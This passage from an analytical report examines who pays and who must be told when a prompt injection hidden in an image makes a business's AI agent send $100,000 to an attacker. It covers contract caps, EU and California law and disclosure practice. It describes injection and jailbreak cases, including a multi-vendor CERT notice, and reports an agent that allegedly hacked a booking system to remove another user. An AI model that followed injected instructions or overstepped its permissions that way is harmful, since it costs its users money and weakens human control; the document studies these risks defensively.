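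Under a new California law, Assembly Bill 316, a company in OpenAI's position can't escape liability by blaming the technology itself. The law applies to defendants that developed or used an AI system. They can still argue that their conduct didn't cause the injury or that others share the responsibility.

OpenAI could argue that nobody could have foreseen such an incident because it had no precedent, but Calo expects that argument to weaken. He thinks later plaintiffs should not find it hard to prove that a company could have anticipated a break-in "now that it's begun to happen". Similarly, once investigators trace one theft to a picture from a commercial generator, the next company in A's position will find it harder to call such a theft unforeseeable. D would still have to overcome the financial-loss rule and prove that a refusal would have made a difference.

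## How is the loss divided among everyone involved?

Business D's best claim is against Company C, which built the agent, but their contract may limit that claim to a small part of the $100,000. The attacker deserves the most blame, but nobody can find them. D's recovery therefore depends mainly on the terms it accepted and on whether the law makes the other companies cover the attacker's share.

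### What the contracts promise

If C promised that the agent would ask for approval before large payments, and the agent didn't, D has a straightforward claim for breach of contract. Without a specific promise, D has to rely on terms the law adds to a contract, such as a requirement that a product be reasonably fit for its purpose. Companies that sell to businesses often exclude those terms.

The standard terms of two model companies show how little a supplier may promise. Terms like these would govern C's claim against Company B, and would apply to D directly if D had bought its agent from the model company.

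Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* offer its services "as is". They exclude indirect losses, such as lost profits and lost data, and cap any other liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. Both limits apply to negligence and strict product liability, as far as the law allows. Customers must also decide when a person should review the model's output. For beta services, Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* set the cap at $1,000 or 12 months' fees, whichever is lower.

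The May 2025 version of OpenAI's business agreement is slightly more generous to customers. OpenAI promised that its services would work largely as documented, and the 12-month cap did not apply if OpenAI was grossly negligent or deliberately did wrong. Anthropic's terms contain no such exception, though a court might impose one. ConductAtlas indicates that OpenAI's January 2026 version keeps the cap and the exclusion of indirect losses.

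Suppose D had bought its agent directly from a model company for $200 a month. A cap of 12 months' fees would limit its claim to $2,400, or 2.4% of its $100,000 loss. If C pays B $2 million a year, the same kind of cap would cover a $100,000 claim in full. But a new injection could hit 30 of C's customers in the same week, and C might then owe $3 million and recover at most $2 million. B could also argue that stolen money is an indirect loss, and if that argument succeeded, C would recover nothing.

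Both agreements can also require the customer to pay the AI company. If an outsider sues OpenAI over an application that a customer built, the customer must cover OpenAI's costs. Anthropic's customers must cover claims related to their inputs, and the attacker's image was an input. The caps don't apply to these promises. So if D sued B, B might be able to make C pay. C would reply that it never agreed to pay for B's own carelessness, and American courts often want clear wording before they read a contract that way.

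OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, make users responsible for what an agent does on their behalf, including any payments. The terms also require users to set appropriate limits, review the agent's actions, monitor their accounts and promptly report errors to their bank. If D had bought its agent from OpenAI and let it pay invoices unsupervised, OpenAI would have a strong defence to D's claim.

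According to the security newsletter secureagentics, the organisation that deploys an agent will usually pay if it goes rogue, at least for now. Many buyers don't seem to realise this. The newsletter describes a chief executive who assumed that the model's provider would be responsible.

Courts don't enforce every limit on liability. In California, for instance, a company can't cap its liability for harm it causes on purpose, but this rule would rarely help the victim of a prompt injection. Both model companies require private arbitration for most disputes, so there may be few public rulings on how these clauses apply to agents.

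### Was the agent's maker careless?

D could also claim that C was negligent. C chose the agent's tools and permissions, knew that injections were a risk, and could have limited payments. The case against B is weaker unless B's model was unusually easy to hijack or B misled C about its safeguards.

C couldn't excuse itself just by showing that its competitors also leave out payment limits. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) cite a 1932 case in which a court found a tugboat's owner careless for not providing a working radio, even though most tugs had none. A radio cost little compared with the cargo it might have saved. Kierans and colleagues also argue that voluntary standards already carry some legal weight, because courts can use them to decide what a reasonable company would do.

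The standards for agents are still unsettled, though. The law firm Foley & Lardner says it is unclear whether a failure to test for prompt injection would fall under negligence, product liability or some future law. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, law professor Ryan Calo says negligence is harder to prove while norms for AI safety are still emerging.

D might not need to explain exactly what went wrong inside the model. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that if a driverless car runs a red light, a court may reasonably infer fault from that alone. D could make the same argument about an agent that sends $100,000 to a stranger. But even a carefully built agent sometimes follows an injected instruction, so the payment by itself is weaker evidence of fault than running a red light. The missing payment limit is better evidence, and D can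 point to it without examining the model.

The financial-loss rule is also an obstacle to D's claims against B and C. D has no contract with B, so it faces much the same problem as it does against Company A. D does have a contract with C, but many American courts leave purely financial losses between a buyer and a seller to their contract. In those courts, D couldn't use a negligence claim to get around C's cap.

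### The EU's product liability directive

A person hurt by a defective product can often claim compensation without proving that anyone was careless. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) extends this rule to software. It covers products that first go on the EU market on or after 9 December 2026, while a 1985 directive still covers older ones. The new directive's preamble treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers, as DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) notes.

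A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires. Courts have to consider all the circumstances, including cybersecurity requirements and the foreseeable effect of other products used with the product. An agent that follows a stranger's instructions could therefore be defective because of poor security, even if every part works as designed. But a product isn't defective merely because a better one exists, so a claimant couldn't win just by showing that a competitor's agent refused the same injection, as Claude Code did in the GhostCommit tests.

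C is the agent's manufacturer, and B's model is probably a component. If a flaw in the model made the agent defective, the claimant can demand the full amount from either company. B is not liable if the defect came from C's design or instructions.

Several rules in the directive would help a victim of prompt injection:

- C can't reduce its liability by pointing out that an attacker also caused the damage.
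- A court can order C to disclose evidence. If the case is still too technically complex to prove, the court must presume a defect that the claimant has shown to be likely.
- C can't escape by showing that the product was safe when it first went on sale, if the defect came from an update under its control or from its failure to supply a necessary one.
- C can't use a contract to limit what it owes the victim.

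The victim's own carelessness can still reduce the compensation. C can also defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may withdraw this defence. The defence wouldn't help C much, since researchers have been warning about prompt injection since 2022.

None of this helps D, because the directive compensates only individuals. D would have to rely on its contract and on national law. Kierans and colleagues note that the EU also considered a separate directive on AI liability but abandoned it in early 2025.

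Now suppose the victim is Elena, who uses the same agent for her personal email. An injection makes the agent delete her family photographs, and she pays a specialist €3,000 to recover them. The directive covers the loss of data that people don't use for work, so if the agent was defective, she can claim the full €3,000 from C, even though the attacker contributed to the damage. C can then try to recover some of the money from B.

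If the agent instead sends €3,000 of Elena's savings to the attacker, the directive probably protects her less well than it does for the loss of her photographs. Besides data, it covers death, injury and damage to property, but it doesn't list stolen money. She could argue that money is property, but the attacker took it without damaging or destroying it. She would probably have to ask her bank for a refund or sue under national law. If the theft caused her a medically recognised psychological injury, she could claim for that under the directive.

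The ban on contractual limits matters a great deal to consumers. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) makes users responsible for everything Claude does on their behalf and caps Anthropic's liability at the greater of $100 or six months' payments. The ban would stop a company from applying a cap like that to Elena's claim for her photographs, but the company could still try to apply it to a claim for her savings.

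### California's ban on blaming the AI

California's Assembly Bill 316 is a much smaller change. It stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm on its own. *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which the bill created, covers anyone who developed, modified or used the system, and still lets defendants present evidence about what they could have foreseen.

Legislators were mostly trying to block the argument before anyone won a case with it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) gives the example of Air Canada, which tried it after its chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and awarded the passenger about 812 Canadian dollars.

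TechNet, an industry group, objected that the bill would create strict liability, or liability without proof of fault. That seems wrong, because plaintiffs must still prove every part of their case. The Legislature also amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify that the other defences remain. The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted".

If California law applied to the running example, C couldn't argue that the agent had decided on its own to pay the attacker. The law would still allow C's better arguments, that a criminal deceived the agent and that D should have supervised the agent. B could argue that C should have limited the payments. The California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025) describes a similar hypothetical dispute, in which a driverless car hits a pedestrian while using navigation software that its maker hadn't tested properly. The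 software company can't blame the software's decision, but it can argue that the carmaker should have fitted a manual override.

California's ban on the defense that an AI acted on its own matters more when there is no attacker to blame. Axios reports that an Australian asked his AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class, and that it allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else. In a California court, neither the user nor the companies behind such an agent could use that defense.

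### Dividing the $100,000

Suppose, for illustration, that a court assigns 50% of the fault to the attacker, 24% to C, 10% to D, and 8% each to A and B. Suppose also that no contract limits any claim and that D has overcome all the obstacles to suing A and B. The result still depends on how the court allocates the missing attacker's $50,000 share.

| Rule | C pays | B pays | A pays | D recovers | D loses |
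|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each company pays only its own share | $24,000 | $8,000 | $8,000 | $40,000 | $60,000 |
| A, B and C are jointly liable | $54,000 | $18,000 | $18,000 | $90,000 | $10,000 |
| Everyone, including D, absorbs part of the attacker's share | $48,000 | $16,000 | $16,000 | $80,000 | $20,000 |

If each company pays only its own share, D bears the attacker's $50,000 as well as its own $10,000. D then bears 60% of the loss, although it was only 10% at fault.

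Under joint liability, D can demand the full $90,000 from any of the three companies. The company that pays can ask the others to contribute in proportion to their fault, which is 24 to 8 to 8. This is very good for D, but it can be harsh on a company with a small share of the fault. If B and C went bankrupt, A would have to pay the full $90,000 despite having 8% of the fault.

If everyone else absorbs part of the attacker's share, each of the other four parties bears twice its own share, because together they hold half the fault. A court that ignored the attacker and divided the fault among the others would reach the same figures. This seems the fairest of the three rules for a dispute between businesses. It is less attractive when the victim is someone like Elena, who can't absorb a loss as easily as a company.

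American states differ on these rules. California generally applies joint liability to financial losses but not to harms such as pain and suffering. Some courts are reluctant to let a careless company pay less by blaming a criminal if the company's job was to guard against that crime.

The choice of rule can change D's recovery by $50,000, far more than A's share of the fault is worth. Suppose A is not liable, as seems likely in the ordinary case, and nobody else takes on its 8% of the fault. If each company pays only its own share, D recovers $32,000 instead of $40,000. Under joint liability, D still recovers $90,000, but C's payment rises to $67,500 and B's to $22,500. Joint liability therefore gives B and C a reason to find out which generator made the image, and they are better equipped to investigate than D.

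Contracts can greatly change these figures. If C's contract caps its liability at $6,000, D recovers only $22,000 when each company pays its own share. Under joint liability, D could try to collect the other $84,000 from A and B. They would object that they never agreed to C's cap and shouldn't have to pay for it. If the court accepted this and limited them to $18,000 each, D would recover $42,000. If there were no cap but B could make C cover B's costs, C would pay $72,000 and B nothing.

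### Make the cheapest protector pay

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the law should generally put the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. That party then has a reason to take the cheapest precaution, and nobody wastes money on a more expensive one.

In the running example, this is probably C. Suppose a payment limit would cost C $20 per customer per year and cut the yearly chance of a $100,000 theft from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. The limit would reduce the average yearly loss by $90. D might get the same protection by having an employee check the agent's payments for five minutes every working day, but at $30 an hour this would cost about $625 a year.

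Who could have avoided the loss most cheaply can depend on the facts. If C supplied a payment limit and D switched it off, D could have avoided the loss at no cost by leaving it on. If the customer told A's staff about the plan, A could have refused at almost no cost. Courts would have to investigate the costs of everyone's precautions in each case, and the legal fees could easily exceed the amount stolen. Companies also couldn't be sure in advance who would pay.

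A simpler version would make C pay unless it proves that someone else could have prevented the loss more easily. C would then have a strong reason to turn on payment limits by default and to keep a record when a customer removes them. D would have less reason to be careful, but the court could still deduct something for D's fault.

### Strict liability for whoever runs the model

A July 2026 post, *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, proposes that anyone who deploys a model should be liable for its actions as if they had taken those actions themselves. Under this rule, Anthropic would be responsible if it ran Claude on Google's computers, and Google would be responsible if it ran another company's open model. The post argues that liability regardless of fault makes companies reduce harm, whereas a fault-based rule encourages them to produce paperwork that makes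 them look blameless.

One commenter added a good argument for the proposal. Under negligence law, a company that studies its model's risks may create evidence that it knew about them, so it may prefer not to study them. The ruling in *Bouck* created a similar problem for companies that scan their customers' requests. A company that must pay regardless of fault doesn't have this reason to avoid learning about the risks.

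The proposal works less well when several companies are involved. If B hosts the model inside D's agent, B would pay the full $100,000, although it had only 8% of the fault in the example and couldn't set D's payment limits. B would probably then require C to add such limits and cover B's losses, so the cost would reach C anyway, as long as C could afford it. The proposal's effect on A, which also ran a model, is unclear. A human designer who had innocently drawn the same picture would normally owe D nothing.

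Other commenters worried that companies would put risky models into subsidiaries with no assets, release model weights so that someone else runs them, or watch their customers much more closely. Some also expected companies to become too cautious about useful work. The post proposes extending the rule to criminal law, which is harder to defend. One commenter pointed out that when a dog bites someone, it may be reasonable to make the owner pay the victim's medical bills, but the law shouldn't treat the owner as if they had bitten the victim themselves.

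Legislators would probably have to introduce strict liability. Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose it on AI makers under current law if they see AI as socially useful. A new law would also have to override contracts, as the EU directive does. Otherwise caps like Anthropic's, which expressly cover strict liability, could leave D with very little.

### Shared responsibility, as in cloud computing

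Cloud computing companies usually publish how security work is divided between them and their customers. The provider protects the buildings, machines and underlying software, while the customer protects its own data, passwords and settings. If a customer leaves a database open to the public, the provider can point to this division to show that closing it was the customer's job.

A similar scheme for agents could formally divide duties between B and C, and make D responsible for choosing which accounts to connect. This could prevent losses caused by each company thinking another was handling a risk. It would also give courts a clearer standard of care. Lior's view is broadly compatible with such a scheme. She thinks the leading AI companies are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but that companies which host or deploy models may deserve a share when their choices contribute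 to the harm.

The comparison with cloud computing is limited because a database is either open to the public or it isn't, whereas one prompt injection may fail against a model and another may work for reasons nobody can explain. Even if everyone does their job properly, the agent might still pay the attacker, and a list of duties doesn't settle who bears the loss in that case.

Suppliers might also use such a scheme to push work onto customers. OpenAI's terms for agents already give users a list of duties without a matching list for OpenAI. A small business may not know what limits are appropriate. According to secureagentics, Britain's data protection regulator has acknowledged that making users responsible for governing their agents probably won't always work. A supplies nothing to D, so it would be outside the scheme unless it joined voluntarily.

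Shared responsibility is useful for setting standards, but it also needs a rule about who pays. For instance, the parties could agree that C pays for any theft that happens even though everyone met their duties, and includes that cost in its price.

### Compulsory insurance

The law could also require companies that sell agents with access to money to insure their customers against theft. The insurer could pay D within weeks, before anyone knew which generator had made the image, and then try to recover the money from the companies at fault. Insurers could charge less for agents with payment limits, which would reward C for adding them.

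If 100,000 businesses used such agents and 1 in 2,000 lost $100,000 each year, the thefts would cost $5 million a year, or $50 per business. If 30% of each premium covered the insurer's costs and profit, the premium would be about $71. Many businesses would pay that to avoid a small chance of losing $100,000.

However, these losses might not arrive steadily. Nearly all agents depend on a few companies' models, so one new injection could work against thousands of businesses at once. If it hit 1% of the insured businesses in a week, claims would total $100 million, about 14 times the year's premiums. An insurer would have to hold large reserves, charge much more, or exclude such attacks, which are the ones customers most need covered.

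In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps liability for a nuclear accident at the maximum insurance available to the industry. Kierans and colleagues suggest that liability caps could encourage AI companies to adopt strict safety standards voluntarily. They also acknowledge that victims or taxpayers may have to bear any losses above the cap.

Nuclear operators remain liable for harm that outsiders cause if the operators' security was inadequate, and Kierans and colleagues think AI companies should bear similar responsibility for misuse of their systems. The comparison fits C fairly well, because C controls what an attacker can do through its agent. It fits A less well, because a nuclear operator can guard its plant, but A loses control of its picture as soon as the customer downloads it.

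Insurers would also need to know how often these thefts happen, how much they cost and which products they affect. Car insurers have data on millions of past accidents, but there are very few public reports of money stolen through agents. Until businesses report more of their losses, insurers will have to guess how much to charge, and if the law requires C to buy insurance, C could have to pay far too much for it.

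## Who should be told, and by whom?

Business D should tell its bank and Company C as soon as it notices the theft, and C should tell Company B. Someone should also send the image to Company A, which can check what else the same customer made. As of December 2026, none of the main EU and Californian laws on reporting AI and software incidents would require anyone to do that.

### How disclosure normally works

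A researcher who finds a security flaw usually follows coordinated disclosure, which means telling the affected company privately and publishing after it has had time to respond, often 90 days. The delay protects users, because criminals can also read what is published, and the deadline gives the company a reason to act. This works well when a single company made the product and is able and willing to fix it.

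A cross-vendor case can involve many more companies. The GhostCommit image, for example, worked against two coding products running three companies' models. Because Google made one of the products and one of the models, a finder would have had four companies to tell: Anysphere, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. If someone had made the image with a commercial generator, the finder would also have had the generator's maker to tell.

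Each company could plausibly pass the report on to someone else. The model company could say that the same model refused in a different product, the product company that the model followed a stranger's instructions, and the generator company that its tool only produced an image. The companies would also need to agree on a publication date, because if one fixed its product in a week and announced the fix, it could expose the others' customers.

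A finder may not know which companies to contact. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, point out that many AI applications rely on another company's model without making this clear. They recommend that the application's seller either forward relevant reports to the model's provider or say which AI services it uses and where to report flaws in them.

### What the companies' policies cover

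Three researchers from the University of Edinburgh studied how 264 AI vendors handled reports of flaws from outsiders. They took the vendors from product lists by the market-research company Gartner, then looked for each vendor's policy on its website, on the main platforms for reporting flaws, and through search engines.

Of the vendors studied, 96 (36%) had no public reporting channel. Another 40% ran bug bounties, which pay for valid reports, and 16% accepted reports without paying. The rest gave little more than a contact address. Only 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI security. Among companies that make models, 48% mentioned it and 8% had no reporting channel.

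The next table shows how often the policies accepted or excluded four kinds of problem.

| Kind of problem | Accepted | Excluded | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 | 27% |

The 71% for prompt injection comes from only 14 mentions, so at most 10 of the 264 vendors explicitly accepted such reports. Others may accept them in practice. For example, Anysphere's policy for Cursor did not mention AI flaws, but the company had fixed one that let attackers use prompt injection to run code of their choice.

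For Company A, the more relevant category is probably harmful output, because its generator produced something that harms another company's customer and has not itself followed an injected instruction. Fewer than half of the policies that mentioned harmful output accepted reports about it. None of the study's categories specifically covers content that attacks someone else's AI system.

These figures run only to August 2025, and companies were changing their policies quickly. At least 20 made changes related to AI in 2024, and more than 15 did so in the first eight months of 2025.

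### "It's not our problem"

Some researchers say that even companies with a reporting channel turn them away. Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI* says that researchers at its author's company found ways to steal data through AI tools, exploit AI browsers and corrupt what AI systems remember. When they reported these flaws, the vendors "almost universally" replied that the problem was not theirs. According to the article, the vendors accepted responsibility for the model but considered prompt injections, browser flaws and user mistakes out of scope. The article does not name the vendors or count the reports, so it is hard to tell how typical this was.

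The companies have reasons for excluding some reports. Piao and colleagues quote OpenAI's explanation that problems with a model's security "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". OpenAI asked people to report these problems through a separate channel, which paid no reward. Google excluded jailbreaks partly because a jailbreak affects only the user's own session, and partly because it may be impossible to prevent them all. Eight vendors mentioned a lack of demonstrable harm, and five said such problems were hard to reproduce.

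Google's first reason is a good one for jailbreaks, but it doesn't apply to an injection that reaches someone else's agent. One policy in the study set a more useful test, accepting a report only if the model's output changes a victim's account or data. D's loss would easily meet that test at B or C, but it might not at A, whose model only produced the image.

A company can reasonably limit which reports of strange model output it pays for and still read the others. If C receives a report that is actually about B's model, C can forward it in a few minutes, whereas the finder might spend days looking for the right person at B.

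### Is a single injection worth reporting?

*There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* argues that private reporting is the wrong response to most injections. Nobody can fix prompt injection, and blocking one version does little good because someone will find another, often on the same day. Announcing a fix then gives customers false confidence. On this view, injections demonstrate a risk that the vendor chose to take when it gave its agent so much power, and buyers need to see them to make an informed choice. The essay still supports private disclosure of faults in an agent's architecture, since vendors can make risky choices without realising it.

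The essay proposes treating injections like malicious software. When security companies find a new virus, they share its hash (a short code computed from the file) so that everyone else can recognise it, rather than reporting the virus privately to Microsoft.

The essay is right that a long period of secrecy makes little sense when no complete fix is coming. But the comparison with viruses has a weakness. A hash lets defenders recognise a file without being able to recreate it. An injection is often a few sentences, and changing one word produces a different hash, so defenders would have to share the sentences themselves, which would give every reader a working attack.

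A finder also often can't tell whether an injection worked because of a general weakness or a repairable fault. In Anthropic's coding tests, for example, an outsider with one successful injection against Fable 5.1 would probably not have known that a filter had redirected the request to an older model, but Anthropic could discover this from its records. If outsiders reported only faults they had already identified in the architecture, they would fail to report some of the most useful ones.

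Even when the underlying weakness remains, C can narrow the agent's permissions and B can update its screening software. A report also adds to the very limited public evidence on how often these attacks happen.

A sensible policy would be to report the injection privately, wait weeks rather than months, and then publish the kind of weakness it used and the damage it could do, but not its working text. C doesn't need 90 days to lower a payment limit. If criminals are already using the injection, C should warn its customers immediately.

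### Reaching several companies at once

A finder who doesn't want to negotiate with four companies can ask a coordinator to do it. The CERT Coordination Center, at Carnegie Mellon University, has long done this for ordinary software. Its *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) shows how the same process worked for AI. Two people had each found a jailbreak that worked in almost the same form on different companies' chatbots, with one affecting eight services and the other seven.

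According to the notice, the center told Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral and OpenAI on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April. It published the notice on 25 April, so the companies had between 17 and 50 days to respond. The notice reports that various vendors had made statements and changed their services, but it prints only DeepSeek's statement. DeepSeek described the problem as a traditional jailbreak, not a flaw in its architecture, and promised to keep improving its protections.

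This succeeded in one important respect, since seven competitors heard about the problem from a neutral organisation before the public did. But they all had the same weakness in their own products, whereas A, B and C in the running example have different roles, so the coordinator would have to ask each for something different. It would also have to persuade A to act on a report about an agent that A didn't make.

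The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association, publishes guidelines for cases that involve several parties. The guidelines advise companies to find out early who else is affected, agree on when to publish, and bring in a coordinator if they can't manage this themselves. They are voluntary and mainly address flaws that spread through shared software. B and C could follow them without much trouble, but might not think to include A, since it supplies nothing to either company.

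The CVE catalogue gives each publicly known software flaw its own number, so that people discussing a flaw know they mean the same one. A specific fault in C's agent, such as one that lets an injection run code, could have an entry. The catalogue is a poor fit for A's part in the theft, because A's generator worked as designed. And because the catalogue lists only flaws, A wouldn't learn from an entry that one of its customers had robbed D.

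Piao and colleagues mention earlier calls for relays that would pass reports along the AI supply chain. With such a relay, a finder could send one report to a central office, which would forward it to every affected developer and record who had replied. This would make it harder for each company to assume that another was dealing with the problem. But a relay that followed only the supply chain would pass reports between B and C and miss A. It would need to include companies whose models make content, even when they have no connection to the agent. The relay would also hold details of many unfixed flaws in one place, so it would need excellent security.

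### What the law requires

The next table summarises three laws that require some companies to report incidents.

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Who receives the report | First deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | The manufacturer of a hardware or software product | A flaw that attackers are exploiting, or a severe security incident | A national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency | 24 hours |
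| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | The model's provider | A serious incident | The European Commission's AI Office | "Without undue delay" |
| California's SB 53 | The developer of a frontier model | A critical safety incident | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act is the most likely of the three to apply to a theft like D's. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* confirms that the Act's reporting duties took effect on 11 September 2026. Most other rules start on 11 December 2027. C counts as a manufacturer if it sells the agent under its own name, even though B built the model inside it.

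Whether the Act covers C's agent depends on how D uses it. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*, a law firm's guide, explains that software customers only access remotely is out of scope, unless it supports a product that the Act covers. The Act would probably cover an agent that D installs on its computers but probably not one that D uses only through a website, although an attacker could rob D just as easily through either.

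If the Act applies, C must report once it has reliable evidence that an attacker has exploited a flaw in the agent. It must also report severe incidents, including those that damage the product's ability to protect important data or functions. An injection that takes control of payments seems to qualify. The reporting period starts when C, after an initial assessment, is reasonably certain of what happened.

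Suppose D complains on Monday morning, and C becomes reasonably certain at 3 p.m. on Tuesday that an injection caused the payment. C must send an early warning by 3 p.m. on Wednesday and a fuller notification by 3 p.m. on Friday. For an exploited flaw, the final report is due within 14 days after a measure to correct or mitigate it becomes available. This deadline can apply even to prompt injection, because a payment limit can mitigate the flaw without removing it. For a severe incident, the final report is due within a month of the fuller notification.

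C must also inform the affected users and, where appropriate, all users. If C is too slow, the national response team can inform them. The maximum fine for failing to report is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

From December 2027, C will also have to report flaws in a component to the company that makes it. It is unclear whether this duty will cover B's model if B runs it on its own servers. Under draft guidance, as Sorena summarises it, another company's general-purpose service would not normally count as part of the manufacturer's product. C can avoid the uncertainty by agreeing in its contract with B that each will quickly warn the other.

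The Act doesn't require C to tell A anything. A's image is not a component of C's agent, and the theft doesn't reveal a security flaw in A's generator. C's final report must include any available information about the attacker, so the authorities might learn that the image came from A. But the Act doesn't specifically require them to tell A.

D or a researcher can also report voluntarily. If the report concerns an exploited flaw or a severe incident, the response team must inform the manufacturer without undue delay. This gives D a way to reach C if C ignores D's emails, but the message again goes to the maker of the attacked product. Under the Act, reporting does not in itself increase anyone's liability, which may reassure a company worried about creating evidence against itself.

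### The AI Act

The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office. An accompanying voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

B would be covered if its model is powerful enough, and A might be covered if its image generator is part of such a model. A serious incident can include serious harm to property, but it is unclear whether one theft of $100,000 would qualify. The Act has separate reporting rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants. Using an agent to pay invoices would not normally count as high-risk.

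Even if B had to report the theft, it would report to regulators and would have no duty under these rules to send A a copy.

### California's SB 53

California's law sets a much higher threshold. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

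Most of the incidents on the law's list involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage or losses. More than 10,000 thefts like D's would have to arise from a single incident to reach the financial threshold. The list also includes a model deceiving its own developer in a way that substantially increases the risk of a catastrophe, but that isn't what happened to D. The definition of a catastrophe also leaves out harm to which the model did not materially contribute, which would help A if ordinary software could have made the same picture.

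California concluded that the break-in at Hugging Face did not reach the threshold either, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told Pho that Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed an earlier, broader bill. After the incident, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

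In November, California officials recommended that companies report more kinds of safety incident, the Governor announced in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The recommendation is not law. New York and Illinois have enacted laws that include incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

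A lower threshold might not help A find out about D. SB 53 lets members of the public report incidents, but all reports go to the state, and developers' reports are exempt from public-records requests. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary, but the details will be anonymised and combined, so a company can't use it to find one thief's account.

### Who should tell whom in the running example

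Since no law would bring the information to A, the parties would have to do it themselves. A reasonable sequence might be:

| Who | Tells whom | What to send | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business D | Its bank, the police and Company C | The payment details and, for C, the original email and image | Within the hour, if possible |
| Company C | Company B, C's other customers and any authority the law requires | The image and the agent's records for B, and protective steps for customers | Within a day |
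| Company B | Other companies that build agents on its model | The type of attack and how to limit it | Within a few days |
| Company C, or B if C doesn't | Company A | The original image file and the date of the attack | As soon as it suspects that A's generator made the image |
| Company A | The police and any other likely targets | What the account's records show, as far as the law allows | As soon as a person has checked |

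D should call its bank first because the bank may still be able to stop the payment. D should also keep the original image file, because a screenshot may lose the provenance mark, which is metadata or an invisible watermark showing which system made the file. Without one, C may have to ask several generator companies to search their records. C can send them the image without the rest of D's correspondence, so that they don't learn more about D than they need to.

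Telling B and C matters much more than telling A. Suppose the attacker steals $100,000 from a different customer of C every day for 20 days, and D is the third victim. If C blocks the attack that evening, it prevents 17 thefts and saves its customers $1.7 million. Suppose instead that only A acts, by closing the attacker's account. This can't prevent thefts for which the attacker already has the images. If half of the remaining thefts need new images, and there is a 90% chance that the attacker switches to another tool, A prevents an average of 0.85 thefts, worth $85,000. That is only 5% of what C could save, but it still easily justifies sending A an email.

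The calculation leaves out the most valuable information A may have, a list of the customer's other requests. If the customer also made invoices in the names of 30 other suppliers, A could warn those suppliers, and they could alert their own customers. Nobody else could easily find those targets before the attacker reached them.

Receiving this information weakens A's legal position if A keeps serving the customer, so A may have mixed feelings about getting it. This gives D a reason to send clear written notice, and it might tempt A to make itself hard to reach. A should at least publish an address where non-customers can report harm, and have a person read the reports. Piao and colleagues recommend a contact address as the minimum for any AI vendor. A law requiring one would cost generator companies very little.

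A doesn't have to give D the customer's name. Privacy law may prevent this without a court order, and the account may belong to someone whose password the attacker stole. But A can preserve the records, tell D that it has done so and explain how the police can request them.

Sometimes A will be the first to notice an attack. If a customer says that an image is meant to hijack a particular company's agent, A should warn that company, even without evidence that anyone has lost money. If the customer names a business they want to rob, A should warn that business too. A could also report the threat to a national response team under the Cyber Resilience Act, but the team's duty to inform the manufacturer covers only exploited flaws and severe incidents, so A shouldn't rely on the team to pass on a warning about an attack that hasn't happened yet. If the evidence is weaker, such as several slightly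 odd invoices, warning outsiders would mostly spread suspicion about innocent customers.

If a researcher finds the weakness before any criminal does, nobody has to trace a thief or recover money. The researcher should normally tell C first, because C can change the agent's permissions fastest, and should also tell B if the same attack works in other products that use B's model. A needs to know only if its generator made the attack noticeably more effective than ordinary software would have.

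## How do the AI companies work together on this?

The leading AI companies share some information about attacks on their models, but Business D could not use any of their public arrangements to find out whose account made the image. The most useful thing they offer D is a hidden mark in the image, which may show which company's generator made it. D would then have to persuade that company to search its records.

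### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In March 2025, all six signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information with one another, which the Forum announced in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. It covers three kinds of information:

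- flaws in models, such as jailbreaks and inputs designed to make a model misbehave
- threats, meaning attempts to break into a model or manipulate it, including information about who may be behind them
- worrying capabilities, such as helping to develop biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks

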